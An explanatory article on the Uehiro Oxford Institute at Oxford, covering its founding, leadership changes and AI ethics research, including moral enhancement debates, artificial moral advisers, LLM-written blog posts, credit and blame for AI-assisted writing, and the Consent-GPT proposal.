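# The Uehiro Oxford Institute (formerly the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics) and its work on AI ethics

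## The institution, its leaders and its AI programme

The Uehiro Oxford Institute is a University of Oxford research institute for practical ethics, the branch of philosophy that applies moral argument to particular decisions and policies, such as whether doctors may override a patient's refusal of treatment or how insurers may use genetic test results. It opened on 1 October 2024 and replaced the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which the doctor and philosopher Julian Savulescu founded in 2003. Much of the Centre's work was on medicine, and artificial intelligence became a regular subject there in the early 2020s.

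Much of the AI work concerns large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and respond to text, such as the model behind ChatGPT. A personalised LLM is adapted to one person's writings or records so that it imitates that person's style or predicts their choices. A scholar might use one to draft a paper in their own style, and a hospital might use one to estimate what an unconscious patient would have chosen.

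Oxford also has a separate Institute for Ethics in AI, directed by Edward Harcourt. The University of Oxford's *Professor Edward Harcourt* describes his views on AI.

### From a chair to an endowed institute

The Institute is named after a Japanese donor, the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a nonprofit founded in 1987 that promotes moral education in Japan. Roger Crisp, the moral philosopher who led the Institute for its first two years, described how the gift came about in the Institute's *Annual report 2024-25* (2025). In the late 1990s the University held talks with the Foundation, then chaired by Eiji Uehiro, and the Foundation decided to fund a professorship of practical ethics. Savulescu has held that chair since 2002. He wanted the subject to be more firmly established in Oxford than one professor could make it, and he persuaded the Foundation to support a research centre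 as well. The Centre opened in 2003 within the Faculty of Philosophy.

The Centre stayed in the Faculty of Philosophy for two decades. In February 2024 Tetsuji Uehiro, by then the Foundation's chairman, and Oxford's Vice-Chancellor, Irene Tracey, signed a gift agreement in Tokyo that turned the Centre into a larger Institute. Crisp wrote in the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) that it was moved because the new Institute would be big enough to sit directly within the Humanities Division, independent of any faculty. The Division is the level of the University above the Faculty of Philosophy, so the Institute is now alongside the Faculty and no longer one of its research centres.

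The funding also became an endowment. The deputy director, Dominic Wilkinson, described the Foundation's support as continuing "in perpetuity". Oxford Humanities (2024) said in its launch announcement that the gift pays for postdoctoral fellowships, senior appointments and graduate scholarships, but did not state the amount. It also promised "ethics consultancy", meaning help for outside groups facing a moral problem in their own work.

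The institute dropped the words "practical ethics" from its name when it moved. Crisp explained the change by saying that the question is still philosophical and practical (how should one live, and how should one act?), but that answering it takes more than philosophers. In line with this, the research fellows who arrived in 2025–26 include an experimental moral psychologist and a philosopher who is also a practising lawyer.

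### Three directors, and a vacancy

Savulescu directed the Centre from 2003 until August 2022, when he left for the National University of Singapore (NUS) to become Chen Su Lan Centennial Professor in Medical Ethics and head of its Centre for Biomedical Ethics. Crisp, who succeeded him, wrote in the Uehiro Centre's *Annual Report 2022-23* (2023) that Savulescu would hold the Singapore post for six years.

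Savulescu gave up the directorship in 2022 but kept the Oxford chair. His curriculum vitae of September 2025, the National University of Singapore's *Professor Julian Savulescu* (2025), shows that he has held the chair without a break since 2002, and at 20% of full time since August 2022. The Institute's report of April 2025 also presented him as Uehiro Chair. When the philosophy news site Daily Nous reported the move in *Savulescu from Oxford to NUS*, it first wrote as though he had left Oxford, then added a correction from Chris Timpson that he was staying on as Uehiro Professor with reduced hours. Two biographies, one from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics itself and the other SingHealth Academy's *Prof Julian Savulescu*, say he held the chair from 2002 to 2022, probably because they confused it with the directorship.

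Crisp wrote in the 2023–24 report that he became director in August 2022, and he signed the 2022–23 report as director. That makes his tenure a little over four years, two leading the Centre and two leading the Institute. But in *New Interim Director for UOI*, the notice that marked the end of his tenure in 2026, the Uehiro Oxford Institute thanked him for his leadership "over the last three years". Crisp's dated statement is the better evidence, and the three years may be a loose count of the period of transition.

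Thomas Douglas became interim director on 1 October 2026. He is Professor of Applied Philosophy, was previously the Institute's director of research, and is best known in this field for a book on the right against mental interference. The University advertised the permanent directorship as a full-time post on 8 July 2026 in *Director* (2026), and applications closed at midday on 2 September. The Humanities Division said in *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute* that Douglas would provide continuity while it made the permanent appointment. Oxford appears not to have announced a permanent director as of early December 2026. The choice matters for the AI work because the Institute offered candidates "significant scope" to shape its strategy, and much of its AI research depends on particular people and fixed-term grants.

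### Oxford and Singapore

Savulescu's move spread the AI work across two universities. He still leads projects at both, and his current funders include AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme. Brian Earp, who has written with him on language models, was a research fellow in Oxford until October 2024 and now works in Singapore.

Earp also leads the Oxford-NUS Centre for Neuroethics and Society, a joint venture of the two universities. It began in 2024 within psychiatry at Oxford, with the Institute and Savulescu's Centre for Biomedical Ethics as partners. It is not a department of the Institute, though papers from the two often have the same authors. It studies neurotechnology, AI, social media, psychoactive drugs and moral development, and its researchers combine philosophical argument with surveys and experiments on public attitudes.

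A paper's date matters when attributing it to an institution. Earp moved during the period when researchers in Oxford and Singapore were writing LLM papers together, so his 2023 papers are by a fellow of the Centre and his 2025 papers come from NUS. Savulescu has belonged to both institutions throughout. The table lists the main people's positions as given in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026), updated for Douglas.

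| Researcher | Place and post | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Douglas | Oxford; interim director | Influence on minds; predicting depression |
| Jonathan Pugh | Oxford; salary from the master's degree | Insurance and predictive technologies |
| Joost Mollen, Kim Leontiev | Oxford; the Institute's own funds | Insurance and predictive technologies |
| Hazem Zohny | Oxford; external funds | LLMs in moral reasoning and health care; university policy |
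| Cristina Voinea | Oxford; external funds | The European project CAVAA, on awareness in machines |
| Gracie Reinecke | Oxford, based in psychiatry; external funds | Moral thinking in people and AI systems |
| Julian Savulescu | Singapore; Oxford chair at 20% | AI in medicine; moral enhancement (using technology to improve moral conduct) |
| Brian Earp | Singapore; Oxford fellow until October 2024 | Personalised LLMs |

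Although the endowment has made the Institute permanent, three of the researchers who work most on AI, Zohny, Voinea and Reinecke, depend on outside grants.

### Research on AI

The Centre came to AI through medicine. In its *Annual Report 2021-22* (2022), the last of his directorship, Savulescu highlighted the use of AI to choose which embryo to implant in fertility treatment. He noted that clinics were already doing this, although no clinical trial had tested the technique and nobody could see on what basis the software ranked the embryos. He recalled an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background. An embryo-ranking system could make a similar error, for instance by treating an embryo's sex as a sign of its viability, and this would affect which children are born.

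Savulescu also argued that if a doctor receives a recommendation without reasons, doctor and patient have little to discuss, which undercuts the shared decision-making that medical ethics requires. He added that it becomes hard to say who is responsible when the recommendation turns out badly. He proposed studying the reasoning behind the outputs as well as the outcomes, and preferring models that people can interpret, though he admitted that these may be harder and more expensive to build. A clinical trial could show that a system picks embryos well without showing why, and someone who cares only about healthy births might be content with that. Savulescu's case for interpretability therefore has to rest on a duty to give patients reasons, or on errors, such as a drift in the sex ratio, that a trial of pregnancy rates would miss.

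Grants for work on AI followed. The Leverhulme Trust gave Maximilian Kiener, a former student of the Centre, a fellowship of £109,190 for 2021–2024 to write a book on moral responsibility and AI. The European Commission funded the ethics work in a 15-partner project on AI in stroke rehabilitation, as well as the Centre's share of CAVAA. In 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, the University gave Zohny a small sum for "Philosobot", a chatbot about practical ethics. In 2024 the Institute's David Edmonds edited *AI Morality*, a collection for general readers that includes Pugh's chapter on insurance.

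That chapter's subject is now the focus of the main AI project that the Institute funds itself. In 2025 the Institute started an internal competition for small research groups; eight applied and three won funding. Pugh's project, "Predictive Technologies, Ethics, and the Future of Insurance", runs from September 2025 to August 2028. Mollen, who joined as a research fellow, has a doctorate from Delft on the ethics of testing technology in real-world conditions and has worked on AI and health care at the Dutch health ministry. Leontiev, the other fellow, is the philosopher and lawyer mentioned above, whose practice has included technology law.

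The project covers life insurance, critical illness insurance and income protection, which replaces the earnings of someone too ill to work. Insurers charge each customer according to estimated risk. For most of the industry's history they based these estimates on age, smoking and a few questions about health, which sorted customers into broad bands. People in the same band paid the same premium, so the lucky among them paid for the unlucky. AI, digital health tools and genetic tests allow much finer estimates. As the bands shrink, each customer's premium moves closer to that customer's own expected cost. At the limit, a person certain to fall ill would have to pay about as much as the policy would pay out, and so would get no protection from it.

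Whether this is unfair depends on what one thinks insurance is for. On one view, a fair premium is an accurate one, and it wrongs healthy customers to charge them extra to cover other people's illnesses. On the other, insurance is a form of solidarity, and people should not pay more for bad luck in their genes. Most people find some appeal in both views, and it seems to matter whether a risk comes from a gene or a habit. Pugh's group takes up these questions in one strand of its work, on fairness, discrimination and solidarity. The other strand concerns privacy, consent and data. A typical worry is that applicants may be free to withhold fitness tracker data but will pay a higher premium if they do, and consent given under that pressure may not be worth much. Workshops with stakeholders are meant to help set the agenda. The project is early in its second year, and there is not yet much to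 report about its conclusions.

Other projects are smaller. Zohny led a project in which members of the public can try out AI "doctors" that talk to patients in different styles, and he ran a series of blog posts that an LLM researched and drafted. Douglas is a partner in a study, led by Sune Holm in Copenhagen, of whether general practitioners could properly use an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of major depression from Danish registry data.

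### Teaching and policy

The Institute's main course is a part-time master's degree, the MSt in Practical Ethics, which it runs with Oxford's department for lifelong learning. In 2025–26 the course drew 108 applications for an intake of 28. The Institute says students like the AI Ethics and Data Ethics modules best. Speakers from Google DeepMind, the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change and Thames Valley Police taught on them. Some students are already senior in law, medicine and AI, so they can presumably use some of what they learn in their work straight away.

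Bitesize Ethics is a free online summer course for the wider public. In 2025 the whole course was on "Ethics in the Age of AI", with classes on relationships between people and AI, data privacy, the loss of meaning that could come with the loss of work, automated moral reasoning and the environmental impact of AI. More than 120 people registered, 86% of them from outside the United Kingdom. Some came for professional training, which the organisers think few others provide in AI ethics. One participant used the opening lecture as the basis for a reflection required by a professional regulator. Earlier that year, three of the Institute's researchers taught a ten-week course at a women's prison on the ethics of technology.

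The clearest example of the Institute's policy work is at Oxford itself, where Zohny joined the University committee on the use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in research and contributed to the policy and its accompanying answers to common questions. The policy is Oxford's and doesn't necessarily represent the views of Zohny or the Institute. Pugh, who leads the Institute's policy work, has built a decision aid for museum trustees considering whether to return a cultural object. It takes them through structured questions and records their reasons, but leaves the decision to them. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *About Us*, the founders listed how AI could improve ethical decision-making, rather than hinder it, among the Institute's research questions.

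## Moral enhancement and AI as a moral adviser

The hope that technology could improve people's ethical decisions predates the Institute and first centred on drugs and genetic modification. In 2008 Savulescu and the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson published a paper calling for moral enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's moral motives, judgment or conduct. They developed the argument in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Savulescu later proposed moral software, starting from the same low opinion of human moral psychology. Software is a much gentler remedy, perhaps too gentle for the problem that first worried him.

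### Persson and Savulescu's argument

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) restated their case in reply to a critic. They argued that for nearly all of human history, people lived in small groups where everyone knew each other, and their tools could affect only their immediate surroundings. In their view, human moral feeling suits those conditions, and people's sense of justice mostly stops at the edge of their own group, but technology can now affect the whole world and the distant future.

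They added that harming is easier than helping. Any driver could kill several people by ploughing into a crowd, but few people ever get the chance to save that many lives, because others have to be in danger first. A human life also depends on many conditions, and removing one of them is enough to end it. The World Health Organization needed ten years and the cooperation of every country to eradicate smallpox, whereas someone who released the virus in the major airports could start a global epidemic much faster.

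By the middle of the twentieth century, a few states could destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expected that in this century perhaps millions of people would gain similar power through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. Even if very few people want to cause mass death, a population of billions will include some who do. At worst, they could cause what Persson and Savulescu call "Ultimate Harm", making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Making people more intelligent is dangerous in one respect, because it speeds up the science that produces the weapons.

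Persson and Savulescu wanted science to continue, because they thought it necessary for finding a remedy, and they wanted some of it to go into making people morally better. In their view, moral education has achieved little compared with technology in the roughly 2,500 years since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, because people can know what is right without having the will to do it. They considered altruism and a sense of justice the core moral dispositions. Citing evidence from twins, they argued that both have a biological basis, so medicine could in principle strengthen them. They admitted that this might take too long.

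Moral enhancement is poorly suited to the danger they describe, though the danger is real. If a few malicious people can destroy everything, making most people kinder barely reduces the threat. The treatment would have to reach nearly everyone, and the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014), a post on the Centre's Practical Ethics blog, also objected that if people are as morally deficient as the argument for enhancement assumes, then deficient people will design the programme. That objection seems weaker, because it would count equally against schools and laws, which flawed people also designed and which have done some good.

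### Douglas's case for a pill

Thomas Douglas, then in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, defended moral enhancement without appealing to the risk of catastrophe. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) set out to refute the claim that using biomedical technology to enhance healthy people is always morally wrong. Opponents often say that enhanced people gain at everyone else's expense, as when a candidate who has boosted her intelligence takes a job from one who has not. Better moral motives, by contrast, tend to benefit other people.

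Douglas counted a change as a moral enhancement if one could reasonably expect it to give the person better motives overall than she would have had without it. Philosophers disagree about whether good motives depend more on sympathy or on correct reasoning. To avoid relying on one side, Douglas looked for emotions that obstruct good motives on any plausible view, which he called counter-moral emotions. Two examples are a strong aversion to a racial group and an impulse to violence after a mild provocation. The aversion is a bad motive in itself, and it can also block sympathy and bias somebody who is trying to weigh people's claims fairly.

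He then imagined a man called Smith, who will have some bad motives unless he takes a pill that weakens such an emotion. The pill's only effects are those needed to improve his motives and whatever follows from that improvement. Smith chooses freely and for the best possible reasons. Douglas compared him with Jones, who could achieve the same improvement by reflecting on her emotions and working to subdue them. Jones plainly has a reason to do so, and the features that give her that reason, such as the good consequences or the concern for others, are also present in Smith's case.

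Douglas was attacking the claim that all biomedical enhancement is impermissible, and one permissible case is enough to refute it. But no real drug is likely to be as free of unwanted effects as Smith's, so his argument gives little help to anyone deciding whether to take one, and none to a government that wants to add one to the water supply.

### Harris and the freedom to fall

John Harris, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, supported enhancing intelligence but opposed both arguments for enhancing morality directly. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) appealed to the God of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who makes human beings strong enough to resist temptation but free to fall. Harris argued that freedom lies in the gap between knowing the good and doing it. Laws and moral arguments give people reasons to refrain from wrongdoing, but a drug that made wrongdoing impossible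 would remove that freedom, and virtue with it. Harris also doubted that a drug could weaken an aversion to good people without weakening the aversion to wicked ones. He thought the only reliable ways to improve morality were upbringing, education and general improvements in thinking.

Persson and Savulescu replied that enhancement leaves freedom intact, whether or not people can be free when prior causes fully determine what they do. If people can, enhancement would only make those causes lead them more often to do what they believe is right, as already happens with virtuous people. If freedom instead requires choices that nothing determines, no drug could be fully effective, because people's freedom would limit what it could do.

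The second half of this argument is too quick. A drug might work by leaving fewer choices undetermined, and it would then reduce freedom even if it never worked perfectly. The comparison with virtuous people is better. A decent person finds it unthinkable to torture a child, and nobody regards her as less free for it. Harris could answer that she became decent through experience and reasons, which a pill bypasses. But much of her decency presumably came from temperament and a lucky childhood, which she didn't reason her way into either.

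In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011), Douglas argued that Harris's worries show at most that altering emotions is sometimes wrong. He granted that one of them, the risk of altering the wrong emotions and making people morally worse, might become a more serious objection.

Savulescu and Persson also considered a case in which people would lose some freedom. Their "God Machine" is an imaginary supercomputer that predicts everyone's decisions and prevents any decision to do something atrocious, such as murder. People make all their other choices as before. Persson and Savulescu (2016) argued in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that this would leave extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims justifies the restriction. The machine would make serious crime, which the law already forbids, impossible. They wrote that any loss would be "outweighed by the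 fact that there are no victims" (quoted in the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*).

They also considered a person who does the right thing for good reasons, but whose brain contains a device that would have intervened if she had been about to choose wrongly. Because the device never operates, they argued, she seems to deserve as much praise as anyone else. Harris (2016) quoted this passage in *Moral Blindness* but was not persuaded. On his account, being good means choosing for reasons, and the machine removes the possibility of choosing to try to be good.

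Harris and his opponents are partly addressing different questions, since Persson and Savulescu are concerned with the number of victims and Harris with what makes a person good. The God Machine could reduce murders without making anyone a better person. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* draws this distinction. On Douglas's definition, an intervention that only blocks bad acts is not a moral enhancement, because the would-be murderer may keep his motives. The God Machine is better understood as a perfect police force. Anyone inclined to accept it would also want to know who decides which acts count as atrocious.

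### From drugs to advice

The God Machine was imaginary, coercive software. Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, a colleague at the Centre, proposed a milder version in a book chapter, "Moral Artificial Intelligence: Moral AI?", which the Institute's *AI and Digital Ethics* page dates to 2014. Their moral AI would monitor influences on a person's decisions, such as tiredness or surroundings, alert the person to likely biases, and advise on what to do based on that person's own values. Relying on the user's values was partly a response to a long-standing objection to moral enhancement, that people can't agree on what would count as an improvement, because it avoids having to settle that question.

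Alberto Giubilini, then at the Oxford Martin School, developed the idea further with Savulescu in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The paper gave a tactical reason for preferring software. Conservative critics of enhancement objected mainly to biomedical means, which they thought would damage human dignity or authenticity, and did not object to schools or computers. An adviser on a phone is outside the body and its owner can ignore it, so these critics would need a new argument against it. Giubilini and Savulescu did not claim that software was better than drugs, since that depends on whether the conservative objections are sound and on the risks of each method.

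AI advisers also answer Harris's objection, because people remain free to disregard good advice. But advice doesn't make people any more likely to do what they already know is right, which was the whole point of the 2008 proposal. Persson and Savulescu thought that most people lack the will to do right and that a few would like to kill millions. An adviser that serves its user's own values does nothing to stop a terrorist and little to overcome weakness of will. It suits someone who means well but makes mistakes in everyday ethical choices, such as which eggs to buy.

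### How the artificial moral adviser would work

Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser, an AI system that would do the research a decision requires and tell users what to do in light of their own values. In their opening example, a woman who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup, but she may not know what it is made of or where the contents of a particular bin end up. Finding out would take longer than the decision deserves, so she guesses and often falls short of her own standard.

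The user supplies the values. She might enter principles directly, though few people have an explicit moral theory. The adviser could instead ask what she considers right in various situations, infer rules from her answers and store them for later. She could also pick a ready-made version, as when a Catholic who wants to follow Church teaching, but is unsure what it requires in a given case, uses an adviser set up by a Catholic expert.

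Much like a restaurant app, the software then collects information from the surroundings, organises it according to the user's criteria, carries out the task and produces a recommendation. It might estimate the likely consequences of each option. Those estimates would determine the advice for a strict utilitarian, who thinks people should always do what produces the most well-being overall, but for other users the adviser would weigh them against considerations such as a religious duty. It could rank all the options by how well they meet the user's standards instead of recommending only one.

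Suppose a woman who cares about animal welfare and decent wages is choosing a restaurant for dinner with her vegetarian partner. The adviser asks which concern matters more, and she says animals, by about two to one. It finds two affordable places nearby with food her partner can eat. Giubilini and Savulescu gave no formula, but the software could score each place out of ten on both concerns. A vegan café scores 9 for animal welfare and 4 for pay, while a bistro that buys its meat from non-intensive farms scores 6 and 9. Doubling the animal welfare scores gives the café 22 and the bistro 21, so the adviser recommends the café. With equal weights, the bistro would have won by 15 to 13. She can still go to the bistro, and with scores that close she might want to see how the software calculated them. The example also suggests how much the recommendation can depend on a number she made up on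 the spot. The software can find out what a restaurant pays its cooks, but there may be no fact about whether she cares twice as much about animals as about wages, or only one and a half times as much.

Giubilini and Savulescu modelled the adviser on the "ideal observer" of the American philosopher Roderick Firth. On Firth's theory, calling an act right is a claim about how a perfectly informed and impartial observer would react to it. Critics pointed out that no human fits this description, but Giubilini and Savulescu thought software could come closer, with some changes.

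| Feature | Firth's ideal observer | Artificial moral adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows every non-moral fact and can hold them all in mind together | Gathers the facts that the user's values make relevant |
| Disinterest | Favours no particular person or thing | The same, unless the user instructs otherwise |
| Emotion | Has none that sway the judgment | The same, though it may advise on which emotions fit a situation |
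| Consistency | Judges like cases alike | Gives the same advice for the same values, facts and request |
| Normality | Is otherwise like an average person | Is no person; the user contributes the human part |
| Standpoint | Absolute | Relative to the user's values |

The most important difference is that the adviser works out what users ought to do given their own principles, whereas Firth's observer judges what is right. Giubilini and Savulescu thought this respected users' autonomy, and hoped it would strengthen that autonomy by helping people live up to commitments they already have.

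Besides choosing the values, the user still has to approve of the advice and act on it. Giubilini and Savulescu accepted that emotions do more in moral life than provide quick, unreliable guesses. On one view, approving of advice is itself an emotional attitude, which the adviser cannot supply. Emotions also move people to act. To help with this, Giubilini and Savulescu returned to biological methods, so their move from biology to software was incomplete. They suggested that sensors could warn a couple to postpone an argument when low blood sugar was likely to make them aggressive, and that people might learn to change their own brain activity by watching a live display of it, a technique they admitted was in its infancy.

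### Mistaken values and lazy users

An adviser that works from the user's values works equally well for a saint and a psychopath. To deal with this, Giubilini and Savulescu proposed "moral filters", limits set by a panel of moral experts that no user could override. The adviser would then refuse to help with killing or stealing. This would make it useless in the rare case where killing is justified, such as stopping a bomber, but the user would know this and be no worse off than without an adviser. They compared the filters with the basic rules that liberal societies enforce on everybody, whatever their moral outlook.

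Filters may catch a psychopath's values, but they do less about ordinary bad values, such as quiet contempt for poor people. These break no basic rule, and the adviser would help people apply them more efficiently. To address such values, Giubilini and Savulescu relied on users being surprised by the advice. Suppose a man tells the adviser that he is a utilitarian, and it advises him to give half his income to charity. Appalled, he may decide that his intuitions are too selfish, settle on giving a third, or conclude that he was never really a utilitarian. Philosophers use the term reflective equilibrium for this process of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. In its narrow form, a person makes one moral outlook consistent, and in its wide form, she also weighs rival outlooks against each other.

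This answer is attractive, but it works only on people who dislike the advice they get. Someone whose prejudices agree with their principles will find the adviser's recommendations sensible and have no reason to revise anything. Giubilini and Savulescu suggested that the adviser might also propose alternative values or report what admired moral leaders had chosen, and might one day try to persuade the user. It would then need some standard other than the user's own, which would undercut much of the case that it respects autonomy.

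Another worry is that people who delegate moral decisions will get worse at making them. When the Centre interviewed the American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in 2016 about his plan for a moral app, it asked whether the app would make people morally lazy. Giubilini and Savulescu believed that an adviser that asks users about their values could educate them. But they also wanted it to remember the answers and apply them to future choices, and users would have to think less often as it got better at doing so.

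Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers responded in 2020 with a rival proposal, a Socratic assistant. In conversation, the user would put forward a view, and the assistant would ask for her reasons, supply relevant facts, and point out unclear concepts or faulty logic. It would leave the conclusion to her. Later research has taken up the idea. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, from 2026, describes scholars who want such systems to assist moral reflection and leave the verdict to the user.

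The Socratic assistant seems better suited to big decisions, such as whether to move a parent into a care home, because people need to understand and stand by what they decide. It is a poor solution to the problem of the cup, which arose because people don't have time to think carefully about bins. It may be sensible to leave factual research to an adviser and keep questions about values for conversation, although the two were hard to separate in the restaurant example.

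People would also have to trust an AI adviser. In experiments published in 2025, the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted moral advice less when it came from an AI than from a human. Participants trusted both kinds of adviser less when they gave utilitarian advice, and they expected AI to be utilitarian. Even those who agreed with an AI's recommendation expected to disagree with the AI more often in future than with a human adviser. This poses a difficulty for Giubilini and Savulescu's proposed adviser, which is meant to be useful partly because it recommends things that people don't want to hear.

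### Can a language model do moral philosophy?

Giubilini and Savulescu wrote before chatbots became common, and their examples were phone apps and IBM's Watson. Today anyone can describe a dilemma to an LLM and get advice immediately. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe that people increasingly use LLMs as moral advisers. They surveyed 69 papers that test the models' moral competence and found that the tests focus on verdicts at the expense of reasoning. A model can reach a popular verdict for bad reasons, and a user who wants to reflect on the advice needs to know those reasons.

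In the summer of 2025, Hazem Zohny tested this informally by publishing four posts that OpenAI's o3 model had researched and written for the Institute's blog, Practical Ethics. *Practically Prompted* (2025), which introduced the series, asked whether an LLM could do more than imitate the blog's style, which moral frameworks it would favour, and whether anybody would want to read the results. Zohny used the same prompt each time, instructing the model to choose a recent news story and write about its ethics. He published the output unedited and added a short commentary.

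In the first post, Practical Ethics' *Practically Prompted #1* (2025), o3 wrote about a new laboratory test that predicts a woman's risk of miscarriage before she conceives, after considering the EU's AI Act, CRISPR therapy and British embryo research. This took 55 seconds, most of them spent trying to keep to 600 words. The post distinguished testing women who have already lost pregnancies from screening healthy women, who have less to gain and may suffer needless worry. It also covered unequal access, data privacy and the lack of evidence that the test reduces miscarriages. The commentary praised the choice of topic and found the analysis broad but shallow. o3 wrote that a test that detects a problem in the womb could encourage people to blame women for miscarriage, but did not mention that a woman might blame herself less if she learned she had a treatable condition.

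The later posts dealt with the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI, age checks on British websites, and live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival. *Practically Prompted*, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's summary of the series, credits o3 with finding morally important stories and getting its facts right. However, the ethical arguments had no references, and o3 tended to use neat three-part frameworks without ever explaining why those three considerations were the right ones. Readers may also want the author's point of view from a commentary, and the model had none. One team's opinion of four posts by one model is thin evidence, and much stronger models have since replaced o3.

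The complaint about frameworks bears on reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people using this method, which comes from John Rawls, start with judgments they have made in suitable conditions and then look for general principles that accommodate them. A writer who picks three principles and applies them has done only part of this, because the principles must also be tested against cases that might overturn them. *Limitations of Computational Morality*, from October 2026, adds that removing contradictions is not enough, because people must also deal with counterexamples and examine their background assumptions about, for instance, what a self is or what counts as harm.

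Philosophers have often described reflective equilibrium too loosely for anyone to program it. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun built a formal model, with a set of commitments and a theory meant to systematise them, to show that the method can be spelled out consistently. Even with a precise method, it isn't obvious what would count as a reliable result. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that several different equilibria may be equally coherent. Two careful people can start from the same judgments and reach different conclusions, so an LLM that gives two answers may have reasoned well both times, or it may have been guessing. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser was supposed to give the same advice whenever the values, facts and request were the same. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, a 2026 attempt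 to build an adviser of this type from several LLMs, reports that the same dilemma can receive different judgments on different runs.

Zohny has also worked on ADEPT, a simulated ethics committee in which LLMs play different characters, debate a policy and vote. The software logs every prompt and rebuttal so that people can replay the debate. In *Press Replay on Ethics*, published by Practical Ethics, he reported that swapping two of the characters changed the arguments and alliances but not the final choice.

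On 24 November 2025, Zohny and Crisp hosted a workshop in Oxford with Akita International University (AIU) in Japan. The Uehiro Oxford Institute lists it under a title about whether LLMs can reliably conduct reflective equilibrium. According to AIU, Zohny's talk tested the method on facial recognition, and the workshop also included a panel on AI in education and talks on medical consent and laziness. Neither institution appears to have published findings from it.

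## Language models that write, explain or choose for a person

An artificial moral adviser leaves its user to act on the advice. Researchers in Oxford and Singapore have also studied language models that take over part of a task, by writing a person's text, explaining an operation in a surgeon's place, or estimating what an unconscious patient would have chosen. Unlike a writer, who can reread a draft before publishing it, an unconscious patient can't correct a prediction. Most of the tests involved models from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

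### Credit and blame for writing with AI

In 2023 Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Earp, Savulescu and colleagues argued that generative AI creates a credit–blame asymmetry, in which people who use it earn less credit for good output but keep the blame for bad output. Credit usually depends on effort, skill or creativity, and someone who types a short prompt contributes little of these. But carelessness is enough for blame, so a person who publishes a false medical claim without checking it is negligent even if AI wrote it. If this is right, a growing share of useful work will be nobody's achievement, and people will have a reason to hide that they used AI.

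A personalised LLM might restore some of the credit, because it draws on the user's earlier work. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,802 people in four countries between July and September 2023. Each participant read one of six versions of a story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin writes the post without an LLM, uses a standard LLM such as ChatGPT, or uses one trained further on Robin's past writing. The post contains either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants then rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

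The table shows how many more points Robin received for using the personalised model than for using the standard one. Cohen's d, in brackets, is the difference divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Country | Participants | Difference in credit | Difference in blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 448 | +14.3 (0.58) | +1.8 (0.11), not significant |
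| United States | 463 | +17.6 (0.68) | −2.7 (0.16), not significant |
| China | 603 | +5.1 (0.26), not significant | +5.3 (0.34) |
| Singapore | 288 | +17.6 (0.68) | +3.7 (0.18), not significant |

The Chinese result for blame disappeared when the team controlled for participants' experience of LLMs and attitudes to technology. Robin received less credit for writing with the standard LLM than for writing by hand, by 18.5 points in the United Kingdom, 24.7 in the United States and 11.8 in China. The team could not make this comparison in Singapore because a programming error spoiled the version without AI.

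Earp and colleagues concluded that people gave Robin about as much credit for using the personalised model as for writing by hand. This slightly overstates the similarity, because credit was still 4 to 7 points lower in all three countries, and a study with groups of this size could easily miss a real difference that large. The theory also predicted that using AI would leave blame unchanged. It did in the United States and China, but British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either kind of LLM than for writing the same disinformation by hand, which made the asymmetry between credit and blame larger than the theory implies.

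Robin skims the post in every version, so the study measured blame for carelessness. It didn't test the case of a writer who checks every claim and still misses an error, which is probably common among professionals. The ratings also don't show what Robin deserves. Robin may already have received credit for the earlier writing, and it isn't obvious that the same effort should earn credit again.

### Consent-GPT

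Before an operation, a patient has to know the main risks and alternatives and agree to go ahead. Surgeons often leave part of the consent conversation to a junior doctor. Allen, Earp and colleagues considered giving the job to an LLM instead in *Consent-GPT* (2023). Jemima Allen, who led the work, is at Monash University in Melbourne.

Their example is Jane, a mother of three who has discussed contraception with her doctor and wants her fallopian tubes tied. Some weeks before surgery, she receives a link to an app that explains the procedure and answers her questions at any hour. A transcript goes into her medical records. On the day of surgery, her doctor briefly confirms what she has learned and that she still consents. The doctor remains responsible for the consent being valid.

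Much of the case for the app rests on how badly hospitals obtain consent now. In a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% had taken consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. Among Irish surgical interns, 73% had never been supervised while taking consent. Allen and colleagues argued that wherever a surgeon may delegate consent to a junior doctor, an LLM would probably do better, and that if the evidence confirms this, doctors may be obliged to prefer the LLM. The argument does not apply where the law forbids delegation. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, for instance, ruled against a neurosurgeon who had left part of the consent conversation to an assistant.

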